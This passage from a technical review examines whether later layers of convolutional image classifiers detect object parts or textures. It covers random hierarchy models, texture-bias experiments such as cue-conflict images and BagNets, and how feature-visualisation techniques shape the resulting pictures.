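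The result shows that convolutional networks use local structure in objects, but not that this structure consists of parts, because shuffling also breaks up edges and patches of fur. For comparison, Deza and colleagues turned each photograph into a texture image and trained networks to predict the original category. Shuffling these images hardly changed the accuracy, which is odd if the networks were using texture, since a full shuffle destroys the local patterns that make up a texture. The networks may have relied on colours, which survive shuffling.

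Training changes each weight in the direction that reduces the classification error, whether or not people have a name for the resulting feature. If fur identifies a dog as reliably as a snout does, a fur detector reduces the error as much as a snout detector.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues looked for detectors of 105 labelled parts in a version of AlexNet trained to detect objects, allowing a detector to combine several units. Only 34 parts had a reasonably reliable detector. These were mostly large parts, such as torsos, or parts that help to identify the object, such as wheels. The average detection score in layer 5 also depended on the training task. On a scale from 0 to 100, it was 23.2 for a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs and 18.1 for one trained on scenes.

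They also found that the network relied mostly on about nine units to recognise each kind of object. Human judges matched 40% of these units to a semantic part, compared with 7% of all units. These units are therefore much more likely to detect parts, as the argument predicts, but most of them did not match a part.

### A texture detector with a perfectly smooth map

The claim that later units respond evenly across a part concerns map smoothness, and a smooth map is no evidence that a unit detects parts. Take a grating, an image of soft-edged stripes whose brightness follows a cosine wave that repeats every 8 pixels. An edge filter gives a strong response at some positions and none at others, so its map oscillates. A second filter, identical except that its stripes are a quarter of a cycle further along, has the same oscillation with its peaks in different places. The two form a quadrature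 pair. With suitable scaling, their responses at position p are cos(2πp/8) and sin(2πp/8):

| Position p (pixels) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 |
| Second filter | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Sum of squares | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Since cos² + sin² = 1 at every position, a unit that adds the two squares has a constant map, which is the smoothest possible. Yet this unit detects a texture, stripes of a particular width and angle. The map of a part detector, such as the wheel detector in the unicycle example, can be very rough. Using map smoothness to identify the part detector would therefore select the texture detector instead.

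This sum of squares is the standard model of complex cells, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to stripes at a given angle wherever the light and dark bands fall. The position of the bands within the cycle is called their phase, so these cells are phase-invariant.

Networks with ReLUs can approximate the effect of squaring filter responses by using absolute values. Adding the rectified response of a filter to that of its mirror image gives the absolute value. Doing this for both filters in the pair and adding the results gives |cos| + |sin|, which varies only between 1 and about 1.41. The complex Gabor units in conv2d1, InceptionV1's second layer, work roughly this way, but they combine several edge filters with similar angles. The layer's filters are 1 by 1, so they pool across channels rather than positions. This produces tolerance to position long before receptive fields are wide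 enough for most parts.

In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues also found phase-invariant units in the early layers of VGG-19. For each unit, they first generated a set of images that differed as much as possible while keeping the average response above 90% of the maximum. They then optimised a larger image so that its crops would, on average, excite the unit. If the crops work nearly as well as the original set, the unit's response doesn't depend on the exact position of the pattern. This was true of a fair number of the units they had classed as texture detectors. Shape detectors, which require a feature in a particular place, responded substantially less to the crops.

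Training produces much of this tolerance. All 256 units in conv3_1 responded to a wider range of images than units in the same architecture with random weights. But this tolerance isn't a general property of trained networks. Cadena and colleagues found far fewer phase-invariant units in the early layers of ResNet-50, which was trained on the same images. Within VGG-19, later layers tended to be less phase-invariant than earlier ones. This goes against the simple idea that position matters less with depth, although the test covered shifts across a unit's whole receptive field, not just small ones.

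### The random hierarchy model

Tolerance to small shifts and the detection of parts may still have a common cause. The best-developed theory of the connection uses artificial data, in which the researchers know every part and can swap or move it.

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini et al., 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, which generates data from the class label downwards. The generator replaces the label with a group of s high-level features, chosen from m equivalent groups. It then replaces each feature with a group of s lower-level features, again chosen from m options, and continues this way for L levels. The network receives only the lowest-level features and the label.

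With two levels and groups of two, the class "dog" might become AB or BC. A might become xy or zx, and B might become yy or xz. The strings xyyy, xyxz, zxyy and zxxz are then all dogs with the structure AB. The groups xy and zx are synonyms because both stand for A, much as two different drawings of an ear both stand for an ear. In the real data the symbols are arbitrary and the rules are random.

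The number of possible strings grows very quickly. With three levels, groups of two, and eight classes, symbols and synonyms, there are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million. Two-layer fully connected networks needed a number of examples proportional to this total. Deep networks needed only about

P* = n_c · m^L

examples, where n_c is the number of classes. Here that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096, or about 0.02% of the possible strings.

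To find out what the deep networks had learned, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced groups of symbols with synonyms and measured how much each layer's representation changed, relative to the typical difference between unrelated strings. Once the training set reached about P* examples, exchanging synonyms at the lowest level barely changed the representations from the second layer onwards, and exchanging synonyms one level higher barely changed them from the third layer onwards. The network thus represented "an A" rather than "xy" or "zx", which is a simple version of detecting a part whatever its exact appearance.

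The explanation is how often each group occurs with each class. The class affects xy and zx only through A, so both have the same statistical relation to the label, which lets gradient descent treat them alike. For groups that aren't synonyms, the relative difference in frequency is typically about √(mv/m^L), where v is the number of symbols. The sampling error with P examples is about √(n_c·m·v/P). Setting the two equal gives P = n_c · m^L, which matches the experiments.

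Deep convolutional networks needed these correlations to learn the task. When Cagnetta and colleagues removed them by making every group equally common in every class, the networks' accuracy stayed close to chance, in some cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. In this model, a network can therefore learn a part only if its small components are individually correlated with the class. The same kind of correlation makes a texture useful for classification.

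### Adding small displacements

In *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, Tomasini and Wyart (2024) added empty space to the model. In their sparse random hierarchy model, each feature shares a small slot with s₀ blanks and can occupy any position in it. With one blank per slot, the group xy can appear as x_y_, x__y, _xy_ or _x_y. A blank at a higher level becomes a run of blanks at lower levels. Small displacements therefore leave the class unchanged, as they usually do in a photograph.

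They then measured how sensitive the second layer was to exchanging synonyms and to moving features within their slots. Both sensitivities dropped at about the training-set size at which the network learned the task. This held for simple convolutional networks, for VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet (a later convolutional design), and for fully connected networks.

A displaced copy of xy also stands for A, so it has the same relation to the label as xy and zx do, and training groups them all together. The network can therefore learn parts and tolerance to position at the same time. This would also explain why networks with low deformation sensitivity tend to classify real images more accurately.

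Blanks increase the number of examples needed. For a convolutional network, the increase is proportional to (s₀ + 1)², regardless of the number of levels. For a network with separate weights at each position, it is proportional to (s₀ + 1)^L. With three levels and one blank per slot, these factors are 4 and 8. Tomasini and Wyart explain the second formula but not the square in the first.

Architecture seems to matter more for real images than for this data. Petrini (2023) reports in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* that training makes fully connected networks less tolerant of deformations, while convolutional networks learn to tolerate them.

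Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) later proved, in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, that a deep convolutional network can learn the model without blanks from roughly m^L examples. Their proof assumes that the filters match the groups in the data, that the label correlates with low-level features, and that the layers are trained one at a time, whereas ordinary training adjusts all layers together. It doesn't establish that shallow networks need exponentially more examples, which remains a conjecture. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves that residual networks can learn another class of hierarchical models, also with layer-by-layer training.

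### What the model leaves out of real images

In the random hierarchy model, a group of symbols never stands for two different features, whereas a small dark circle in a photograph may be a pupil or a button. Every object has the same number of levels, and every feature has the same number of components. No part is hidden or seen from behind. The space between features is blank, while a real background may contain grass or water that helps predict the class.

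Researchers can move or warp a photograph, but Tomasini and Wyart had no way to replace a real object's components with synonyms, so they could not check whether the two kinds of tolerance develop together outside the artificial data. They suggest using diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, to change an image's low-level features while keeping its high-level ones.

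The most important omission here is that no class in the data has a texture, so a network trained on it cannot learn to detect a texture such as fur instead of a part such as a snout. The theory explains how part detectors can arise when parts determine the class, but it cannot predict how many will arise in a network trained on photographs, where texture often predicts the class too.

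## The view that later layers still detect texture

Some researchers believe that networks trained on ImageNet photographs recognise objects mainly by local texture rather than overall shape. A network that can identify a dog by its fur has little need to learn how the dog's parts fit together. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, call this view the texture hypothesis and the standard view the shape hypothesis.

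The dispute is about what networks detect and use, not about smoothness in any of its three senses. Some of the experiments scramble an image or feature map completely, which is far too large a change for measuring sensitivity to deformation.

### A description of texture without positions

A method for generating textures supplied some of the early evidence. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, described a texture by the responses it produces in VGG-19. The exact arrangement of a texture doesn't matter, so the description should record which features occur together but not where. They used the Gram matrix, a table with one entry for each pair of channels in a layer. For channels i and j, the entry is the product of the two responses at each position k, added up over all positions:

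G_ij = Σ_k F_ik · F_jk

Suppose a layer has four positions. One channel responds to fur with 2, 0, 1 and 0, and another responds to brown with 1, 0, 3 and 0. Their entry is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Rearranging the positions in the same way for both channels leaves it at 5. Moving only the brown responses one position to the right, to 0, 1, 0 and 3, reduces it to 0, because no position is now both brown and furry.

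To generate a texture, Gatys and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the Gram matrices matched those of a source image. Matching conv1_1 alone gave images with little more structure than noise. As they added deeper layers, the images reproduced larger structures. When they matched every layer up to the fourth pooling layer, the results for complex natural textures were almost indistinguishable from the sources, although the method sometimes failed on very regular patterns such as brick walls. When the source was an ordinary photograph, the method kept pieces of it but lost their layout, and the pieces grew larger with each added layer. The method did not work with random weights, so it depends on what the network has learned.

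They then tested how well these statistics could be used to identify objects. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of its inputs, on the Gram matrices of ImageNet photographs. Accuracy rose with depth. At the last pooling layer, the classifier's top-5 accuracy (how often the correct label is among its five best guesses) was 87.7%, compared with 88.6% for VGG-19 itself. Gatys and colleagues think this is to be expected, since a photograph's label doesn't depend on where the object appears.

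The result shows that VGG-19's late responses can be used to identify objects even when the positions of those responses are discarded. This supports the texture hypothesis less than it seems to, because the responses need not be to texture. By the same calculation as for VGG-16, a cell in VGG-19's last pooling layer has a theoretical receptive field of 268 pixels, wider than the 224-pixel image. A single response could therefore depend on the layout of a whole dog's head, and the Gram matrix would discard only the position of that response.

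Gram matrices also may not fully capture texture as people see it. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) computed Gram matrices from five layers in each of 12 networks, using 5,640 images that people had sorted into 47 classes such as "striped" and "woven". They then used an algorithm to group the images into 47 clusters by the similarity of their Gram matrices, and measured how much information the clusters gave about the human classes. Complete agreement would give about 5.5 bits. The best layers reached about 2.7 bits, roughly enough to narrow 47 classes down to seven.

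Agreement generally increased with depth, and for most networks it was highest in the last layer tested. This supports the view that later layers still carry information about texture, and suggests that they carry more of it than early layers, at least in a form that matches human categories. Even the highest agreement was low, but this is harder to interpret, because clustering only finds groups that are already far apart and a classifier trained on the same matrices might recover more. de Paolis and colleagues also found no correlation between this agreement and Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks for how well a network predicts activity in the visual cortex and how people behave when recognising objects.

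### Classifying from small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) avoided the problem of wide receptive fields by replacing many of the 3-by-3 filters in ResNet-50 with 1-by-1 filters. Each response in the last convolutional layer then depends on a patch at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels square, depending on the version. The resulting network, called a BagNet, scores each patch for every class and averages the scores over the image. The network cannot use the arrangement of the patches because their order doesn't affect the average.

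BagNets reach 80.5% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet with 17-pixel patches, about the same as AlexNet, and 87.6% with 33-pixel patches. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 93%. Much of the ImageNet task therefore doesn't require a network to relate distant parts of an object.

But a small patch can contain more than texture. When Brendel and Bethge looked for the patches that gave the most evidence for each class, they found beaks for flamingos and lettering for book jackets. For the tench, a large fish, the patches often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Beaks and fingers are parts, so although the experiment counts against the need to detect how parts are arranged over a wide area, it doesn't count against part detectors.

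A BagNet shows what is possible, but an ordinary network might work differently. Brendel and Bethge compared the two in several ways. They used the method of Gatys and colleagues to turn photographs into textures, which made the objects much harder for people to recognise, and found that VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. But VGG-16 has an advantage in this test because the method preserves the statistics of a VGG network's own responses, so the images may keep exactly what such a network uses. The method doesn't work well for ResNets, which prevented a direct comparison.

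Another test measured whether distant regions of an image affect the class score independently. Suppose covering one wheel lowers the score for "bicycle" by 2 and covering the other lowers it by 3. If the network treats the wheels as separate pieces of evidence, covering both should lower it by 5. In VGG-16, the effects of covering regions more than about 30 pixels apart nearly added up in this way. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between regions, so the comparison with BagNets fits VGG-16 better than it fits the deepest ResNets.

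### A cat with elephant skin

Texture and shape normally indicate the same category in a photograph, so it is rarely possible to tell from a correct answer which of them the network used. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made images in which the two indicate different categories. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 images of textures, covering 16 categories such as cat, elephant, clock and bottle. The textures were skin or fur for animals, and often many copies of the object, such as bottles side by side, for manufactured objects. All four networks in the study had classified all of these starting images correctly.

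The researchers then combined the two sets by style transfer, which keeps the layout of one image while matching the Gram matrices of another. This gave 1,280 images, including one of a cat with elephant skin. Ten people saw each image briefly and chose one of the 16 categories. The researchers mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes onto the same categories. The score is the percentage of answers that matched the shape, out of all those that matched either the shape or the texture.

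People chose the shape in 95.9% of these cases, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. All four networks therefore had a texture bias, though AlexNet's was mild. A ResNet trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs, behaved similarly, so the bias was not limited to networks trained on ImageNet.

Geirhos and colleagues also asked a separate group of people to ignore the shapes and choose the texture category, but this group still leaned towards shape. The researchers took this as a sign of how hard it is for people to ignore shape, but it could also mean that the textures were hard to recognise.

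### The effect of the training images

Changing the training images can greatly reduce texture bias, which suggests that the bias doesn't come from convolution itself. Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by giving each ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting. The outlines mostly survived, but texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images gave the shape answer in 81% of the relevant cases, compared with 22% for one trained on the original images.

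They also trained BagNets on the stylised images. The table gives top-5 accuracy for networks trained and tested on the same kind of image. The accuracies for ordinary images differ slightly from those Brendel and Bethge reported.

| Network | Largest region a response can depend on | Ordinary images | Stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Whole image | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
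| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Restricting ResNet-50 to 33-pixel regions lowers its accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on ordinary images and 30 on stylised ones. The network can evidently learn to use larger structures, but training on ordinary ImageNet encourages this only modestly.

Less drastic changes to the images have a similar effect. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) studied data augmentation, which means randomly altering training images to give a network more variety. One standard alteration crops the photograph to a random part, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. The crop may remove most of an animal's outline but leaves plenty of fur. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape score rose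 from 19.5% to 28.4%.

They then kept the random crops and added other alterations one after another. Distorting colours, blurring and adding noise brought the score to 36.1%. Requiring each crop to cover at least 64% of the image raised it to 48.7%, and applying the alterations more often and training for longer raised it to 62.2%. Replacing convolution with attention, an operation that weights neighbouring positions by their content, lowered the score only slightly, from 23.2% to 20.2%.

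As the shape score rose, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Texture is useful there, probably in part because so many of the classes are dog breeds with similar bodies. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared a standard network with a shape-biased version whose filter weights are spaced further apart, so each filter covers a wider area. The shape-biased version was 3.1 percentage points better on sketches and 2.1 points better on silhouettes, but 26.5 points worse on dog breeds. Some of that loss may not come from texture, because spacing the weights apart may also blur small parts such as eyes and ears.

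### Objections to the cue-conflict test

Later critics accept the numbers from the cue-conflict test but dispute what they measure. One problem is that the shape score is a ratio. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. Data from Hermann and colleagues show that this matters in practice. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one whose convolutional layers had learned to tell which way up an image was. The second had a higher shape score, 32.3% against 21.9%, but almost the same share of shape answers, 14.2% against 13.5%. Its score was higher because it gave fewer texture answers, 29.8% against 48.2%.

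The images themselves are another problem. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, note that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up local evidence gets far more evidence of texture than of shape. In a control experiment that supports this objection, Geirhos and colleagues confined the texture to the object's silhouette and found that the networks' texture bias was less pronounced. Burgert and colleagues add that the transferred "texture" contains colours and small shapes, as is obvious when the texture is a crowd of bottles. They also suspect that the answer buttons, which showed an icon of each category, nudged people towards shape.

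Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in a series of images and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the cue-conflict images, agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. A second explanation for the 95.9% human score, then, is that people may have chosen the cat partly because they couldn't identify the elephant skin.

As a replacement, Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS, a set of 6,000 images. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Each image presents one cue in as pure a form as possible, and human agreement is much higher, at 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. The networks choose among all their classes rather than a short list. The score for each image is 1 divided by the rank the network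 gives the correct class, so a correct class ranked second scores 1/2. The texture preference is the average texture score divided by the sum of the average texture and shape scores.

On this measure, ResNet-50's texture preference is 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The new test is cleaner, but it measures whether a network can recognise a clock by its shape and brain coral by its texture, not which cue it follows when an image contains both. A network could therefore score 0.49 and still classify the cat with elephant skin as an elephant. The score also depends on which categories the researchers selected.

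### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicts between cues by weakening one kind of information at a time in 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the squares, and local shape by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but tends to preserve edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people classified the same images under similar conditions. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

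| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after the researchers removed much of the texture, but only 28% after they disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture, and that better training reduces their reliance on local shape. They don't extend this conclusion to every kind of image, since networks they trained on aerial and satellite photographs depended much more on texture.

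However, the shuffle was a stronger manipulation than the filter. By the researchers' measurements, the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape in an image, while the filter left about 52% of the texture. Some of the gap between 80% and 28% must come from this difference. Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the squares meet, which may cause errors in a network that wasn't trained on them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that local shape matters, but weaker evidence that texture matters less.

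In a 224-pixel image, the squares are about 75 pixels wide in the 3-by-3 grid and about 37 in the 6-by-6 grid. The standard ResNet-50 performs well with the larger squares and badly with the smaller ones. If the artificial edges don't explain the difference, the network depends on structures that fit inside 75 pixels but not inside 37. A BagNet can learn to classify ImageNet images without using anything wider than 33 pixels, so an ordinary network apparently uses more than the task requires.

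Structures of this size could be parts such as snouts and wheels. Some would also count as texture under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, which allows a texture to consist of small objects. The two groups disagree partly about the facts and partly about what to call a repeated local shape.

### Whether networks use the arrangement of parts

A visual anagram tests whether a network uses the arrangement of an image's parts, without putting arrangement in conflict with texture. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches that form one animal or object in one order and a different one in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Because both pictures contain the same patches, a network that only counts local features cannot tell them apart. A network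 scores a point only if it names both correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about once in 81 attempts.

Scores varied widely among 86 networks, and BagNets scored close to chance. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and can combine information from any two of them in a single layer, had the best scores, approaching human performance. Accuracy on ImageNet did not predict anagram scores well. One transformer trained on ImageNet labels had an accuracy of 76% and an anagram score of 24%, while another, trained to match images with text, had an accuracy of 75% and an anagram score of 78%. Like the BagNet results, this shows that a network can do well on ImageNet without much sensitivity to global arrangement.

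Training on stylised images hardly changed the anagram score, even though it greatly increases the shape score in the cue-conflict test. This weakens the case for treating a high cue-conflict score as evidence that a network uses the shape of whole objects. Stylised training may instead lead a network to use contours of intermediate size, which would fit inside the anagrams' 64-pixel patches. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that networks that did better on the shapes in cue-conflict images also tended to do better on edge drawings, but not on silhouettes.

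Cutting up an image and shuffling the pieces damages the parts near the cuts as well as the arrangement of the parts. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, avoided this by shuffling features instead of pixels. They trained a base network whose receptive fields were between 11 and 227 pixels wide. They then fixed its weights and trained a second network on its feature maps, either in their original layout or with the positions scrambled. If the second network improves accuracy only with the original layout, it must be using the arrangement of the features.

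On a collection of 75,471 human-drawn sketches, which contain no texture, the second network greatly improved accuracy when the base network had small receptive fields. The improvement was smaller when the positions were scrambled. On ImageNet and a collection of animal photographs, the improvement was modest and disappeared with scrambling. So convolutional networks can learn spatial relations between features, and do so most when texture is missing.

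ImageNet classes differ widely from one another, which the averages don't show. Farahat and colleagues scrambled the features of trained networks and calculated what fraction of its original score each class kept. For base networks with 11-pixel fields, the fraction ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 on ImageNet, compared with 0.61 to 0.96 for the animal photographs. Rapeseed fields, brain coral and zebras were among the ImageNet classes that kept the most, while water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts were among those that lost the most. Any single statement about whether the network uses texture or shape will therefore be wrong for many classes.

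The arrangement of features also seems to help only over a limited area. Even for sketches, widening receptive fields beyond 47 pixels improved results little further, and a square that wide covers about 4% of the image. This agrees fairly well with the results from shuffled squares. Both findings suggest that these networks combine features into something larger than a patch of fur but much smaller than a whole animal.

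Fan, Xian and colleagues went further in *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, concluding that later layers hardly need spatial information. They randomly shuffled the positions in each feature map during both training and testing. On CIFAR-100, which contains 32×32-pixel photographs in 100 classes, doing this in the last 54% of VGG-16's convolutional layers reduced accuracy only from 74.10% to 71.44%.

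The small size of the images explains much of this. The last 54% of the layers are the last seven of 13. The layer just before them, conv3_2, already has a receptive field 32 pixels wide, so a single response can depend on nearly the whole photograph before any shuffling takes place. On full-sized ImageNet photographs, Fan and colleagues report comparable results only for the last 8% of the layers in VGG-16, which is a single layer, and the last 6% in ResNet-50.

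A network that can learn to do without positions may still use them when they are available. When Fan and colleagues trained VGG-16 normally and shuffled positions in the last 30% of its layers only during testing, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 23.49%. This test doesn't isolate the arrangement of parts either, because they shuffled each channel separately. That also destroyed the information about which features occur in the same place, which a texture detector needs as much as a part detector does.

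### Encoding, use and preference

Most of these experiments measure a network's outputs, but the claim that later layers detect texture is about its layers and units. Whether a layer encodes shape, whether the classifier uses it, and whether any unit prefers it are separate questions, and the evidence can support a yes to one and a no to another.

A layer encodes shape if a new classifier can identify the shape from the layer's responses. Hermann and colleagues trained linear classifiers to name either the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images from the responses of networks trained on ImageNet. At AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6%. For ResNet-50, they identified the shape 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9%. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Late layers therefore contain a good deal of information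 about both shape and texture.

The network's classifier uses only some of this shape information. The last convolutional layer of one version of AlexNet favoured shape, but the full network gave the shape answer in only 37.5% of the relevant cases. Hermann and colleagues found that shape became harder to recover in AlexNet's fully connected layers, and in ResNet-50 after the step that averages each feature map over all positions. So some of the texture bias arises after the convolutional layers. A shape score of 22% for ResNet-50 therefore doesn't mean that 78% of its late units detect texture.

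What a unit detects cannot be inferred from what a classifier can decode from its layer, or from the network's final label. Shape was also easier to decode than texture in AlexNet's earlier convolutional layers, where many units detect edges. A linear classifier that receives the response at every position can recognise a cat's outline from the locations of the edge responses, even if no unit in the layer responds to cats or their ears. A network could have hundreds of reliable wheel and snout detectors and still classify the elephant-skinned cat as an elephant, because its final layer gives more weight to skin. To find out whether a late unit detects snouts or fur, a researcher has to measure that unit's responses to snouts without fur and to fur without snouts.

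## The view that visualisation methods create part of the pattern

Researchers usually describe units as texture or part detectors based on pictures, rather than on measured responses to images that separate texture from part, such as a snout with its fur removed. To make these pictures, they must choose what to excite, how to suppress noise and how to display the result. Critics argue that these choices can add texture, smoothness or apparent parts that have little to do with the unit.

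The smoothness in this dispute is mostly a property of the generated picture. It differs from map smoothness, filter smoothness and low deformation sensitivity, and a picture can have soft shading even if the unit's feature map is rough.

### Rewarding a response at every position

Google Research made most of the images in *Feature Visualization* with a channel objective, which adds up one channel's responses over all positions in its feature map. The alternative is to excite the channel at a single position. If a(x, y) is the channel's response in column x and row y, the two targets are:

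channel objective = Σ_(x,y) a(x, y)

single-position objective = a(x₀, y₀)

Suppose a unit detects eyes and responds with 10 to a perfect eye and 6 to a crude one, and there is room for either one perfect eye or two crude ones. The perfect eye scores higher on the single-position objective, by 10 to 6, but the two crude eyes score higher on the channel objective, by 12 to 10. Over a whole image, maximising the channel objective produces rows of small eyes, which look like a texture even though the unit detects a part.

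Google Research notes in the article's appendix that units in mixed3a have small receptive fields, so the pictures for that layer show a tiling of them. The table applies the receptive-field rule to InceptionV1 for an image 224 pixels wide, following the widest filters in each layer.

| Layer | Label in the standard sequence | Widest theoretical field (pixels) | Whole fields that fit side by side |
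|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | Textures | 59 | 3 |
| mixed3b | none | 91 | 2 |
| mixed4a | Patterns | 171 | 1 |
| mixed4b | Parts | 235 | less than 1 |

The labels change from textures to parts over the same layers in which the receptive field grows from about a quarter of the image's width to more than its full width. The visualisation of a mixed3a unit cannot show one large dog's head with so small a field, whatever the unit detects. Tiling can also hide small parts, such as the eyes that some mixed3a units detect.

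But the objective doesn't determine what each tile contains, so it cannot explain why many units in mixed4c produce wheels rather than larger patches of weave.

For mixed4c, Google Research suggests that the single-position objective is often more helpful. But a single patch does not show whether the unit would respond to the same pattern elsewhere in its receptive field. The shifted crops that Cadena, Weis and colleagues tested on VGG-19 are better evidence on that question.

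### Suppressing noise

Without constraints, optimisation produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the unit. *Probing the Probes* (2025) likens these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a network misclassify them.

Google Research doesn't fully understand these patterns but attributes many of them to strided convolutions and pooling. InceptionV1's first layer, for example, has filters 7 pixels wide that move two pixels at a time. Along each axis, pixels alternate between being covered by three filter positions and four, so a pixel can contribute to 9, 12 or 16 responses in a channel. Pixels that contribute to more responses tend to have larger derivatives, so each optimisation step adds a faint checkerboard. The gradient passes back through three stride-two operations when it starts at mixed3a, and through five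 when it starts at mixed5a.

One remedy is to penalise total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ_(i,j) ( |x_(i+1,j) − x_(i,j)| + |x_(i,j+1) − x_(i,j)| )

The optimiser then maximises the unit's response minus λ · TV(x), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 7. The row 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 is equally bright but has a total variation of 1. If fine stripes and a single edge excite a unit equally, the picture will show the edge. Some versions square the differences, which penalises gradual edges less than sharp ones. A jump from 0 to 1 then adds 1 to the sum, but the same rise in four equal steps adds only 1/4.

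Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. If each pixel keeps half its value and adds a quarter of each neighbour's value, the alternating row turns into even grey, while stripes that repeat every 8 pixels keep 85% of their contrast. Only patterns that the optimiser restores faster than the blur removes them will remain. Google Research points out that total variation and blurring also suppress real fine detail, including edges. Both methods could make a fur detector look like a detector of smooth, rounded shapes.

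Jitter means shifting the image at random before each step. Google Research shifted its images by up to 16 pixels, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and rescaled them by up to 5%. A checkerboard that excites a unit only when aligned with the stride stops exciting it after a shift of one pixel, so the checkerboard's contributions to the image tend to cancel. The remaining patterns excite the unit regardless of the shift. A picture made with jitter therefore cannot be used to show that the unit has low deformation sensitivity, because the method selected the pattern for that property.

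Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradients to stripes a pixel wide. With the Fourier parameterisation, the optimiser adjusts the strength of these waves instead of the pixels. It scales each change by how strong that frequency normally is in photographs. Strength is roughly inversely proportional to frequency, so a step that changes a broad wave by 8 units changes one with eight times the frequency by only 1. Broad shapes therefore appear first, and fine detail develops slowly.

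Google Research could not tell whether this only speeds up the optimisation or also changes the result. The images were still improving when the optimisation stopped, so their smoothness depends partly on the number of steps.

These constraints remain in use. *SALVE* (2025) penalises total variation and large pixel values, and applies random transformations to the image. A generative model trained on photographs is a stronger constraint. It produces the most realistic pictures but makes it hard to know whether a detail came from the unit or from the generative model.

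Google Research used the same settings throughout *Feature Visualization* unless otherwise noted, so noise suppression alone cannot explain why the pictures for mixed3a and mixed4c differ. It may still exaggerate the difference, because the constraints favour large, smooth shapes, which fit in a wide receptive field but not in a narrow one.

### Enlarging a small feature map

Displaying a feature map can itself make the map look smooth. A conv5_3 map in VGG-16 has only 14 by 14 cells, so software usually enlarges it to the size of the photograph. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, fills each new pixel with a weighted average of the four nearest cells. Between two neighbouring cells in a row with values a and b, the value at a fraction t of the distance from the first to the second is (1 − t)a + tb.

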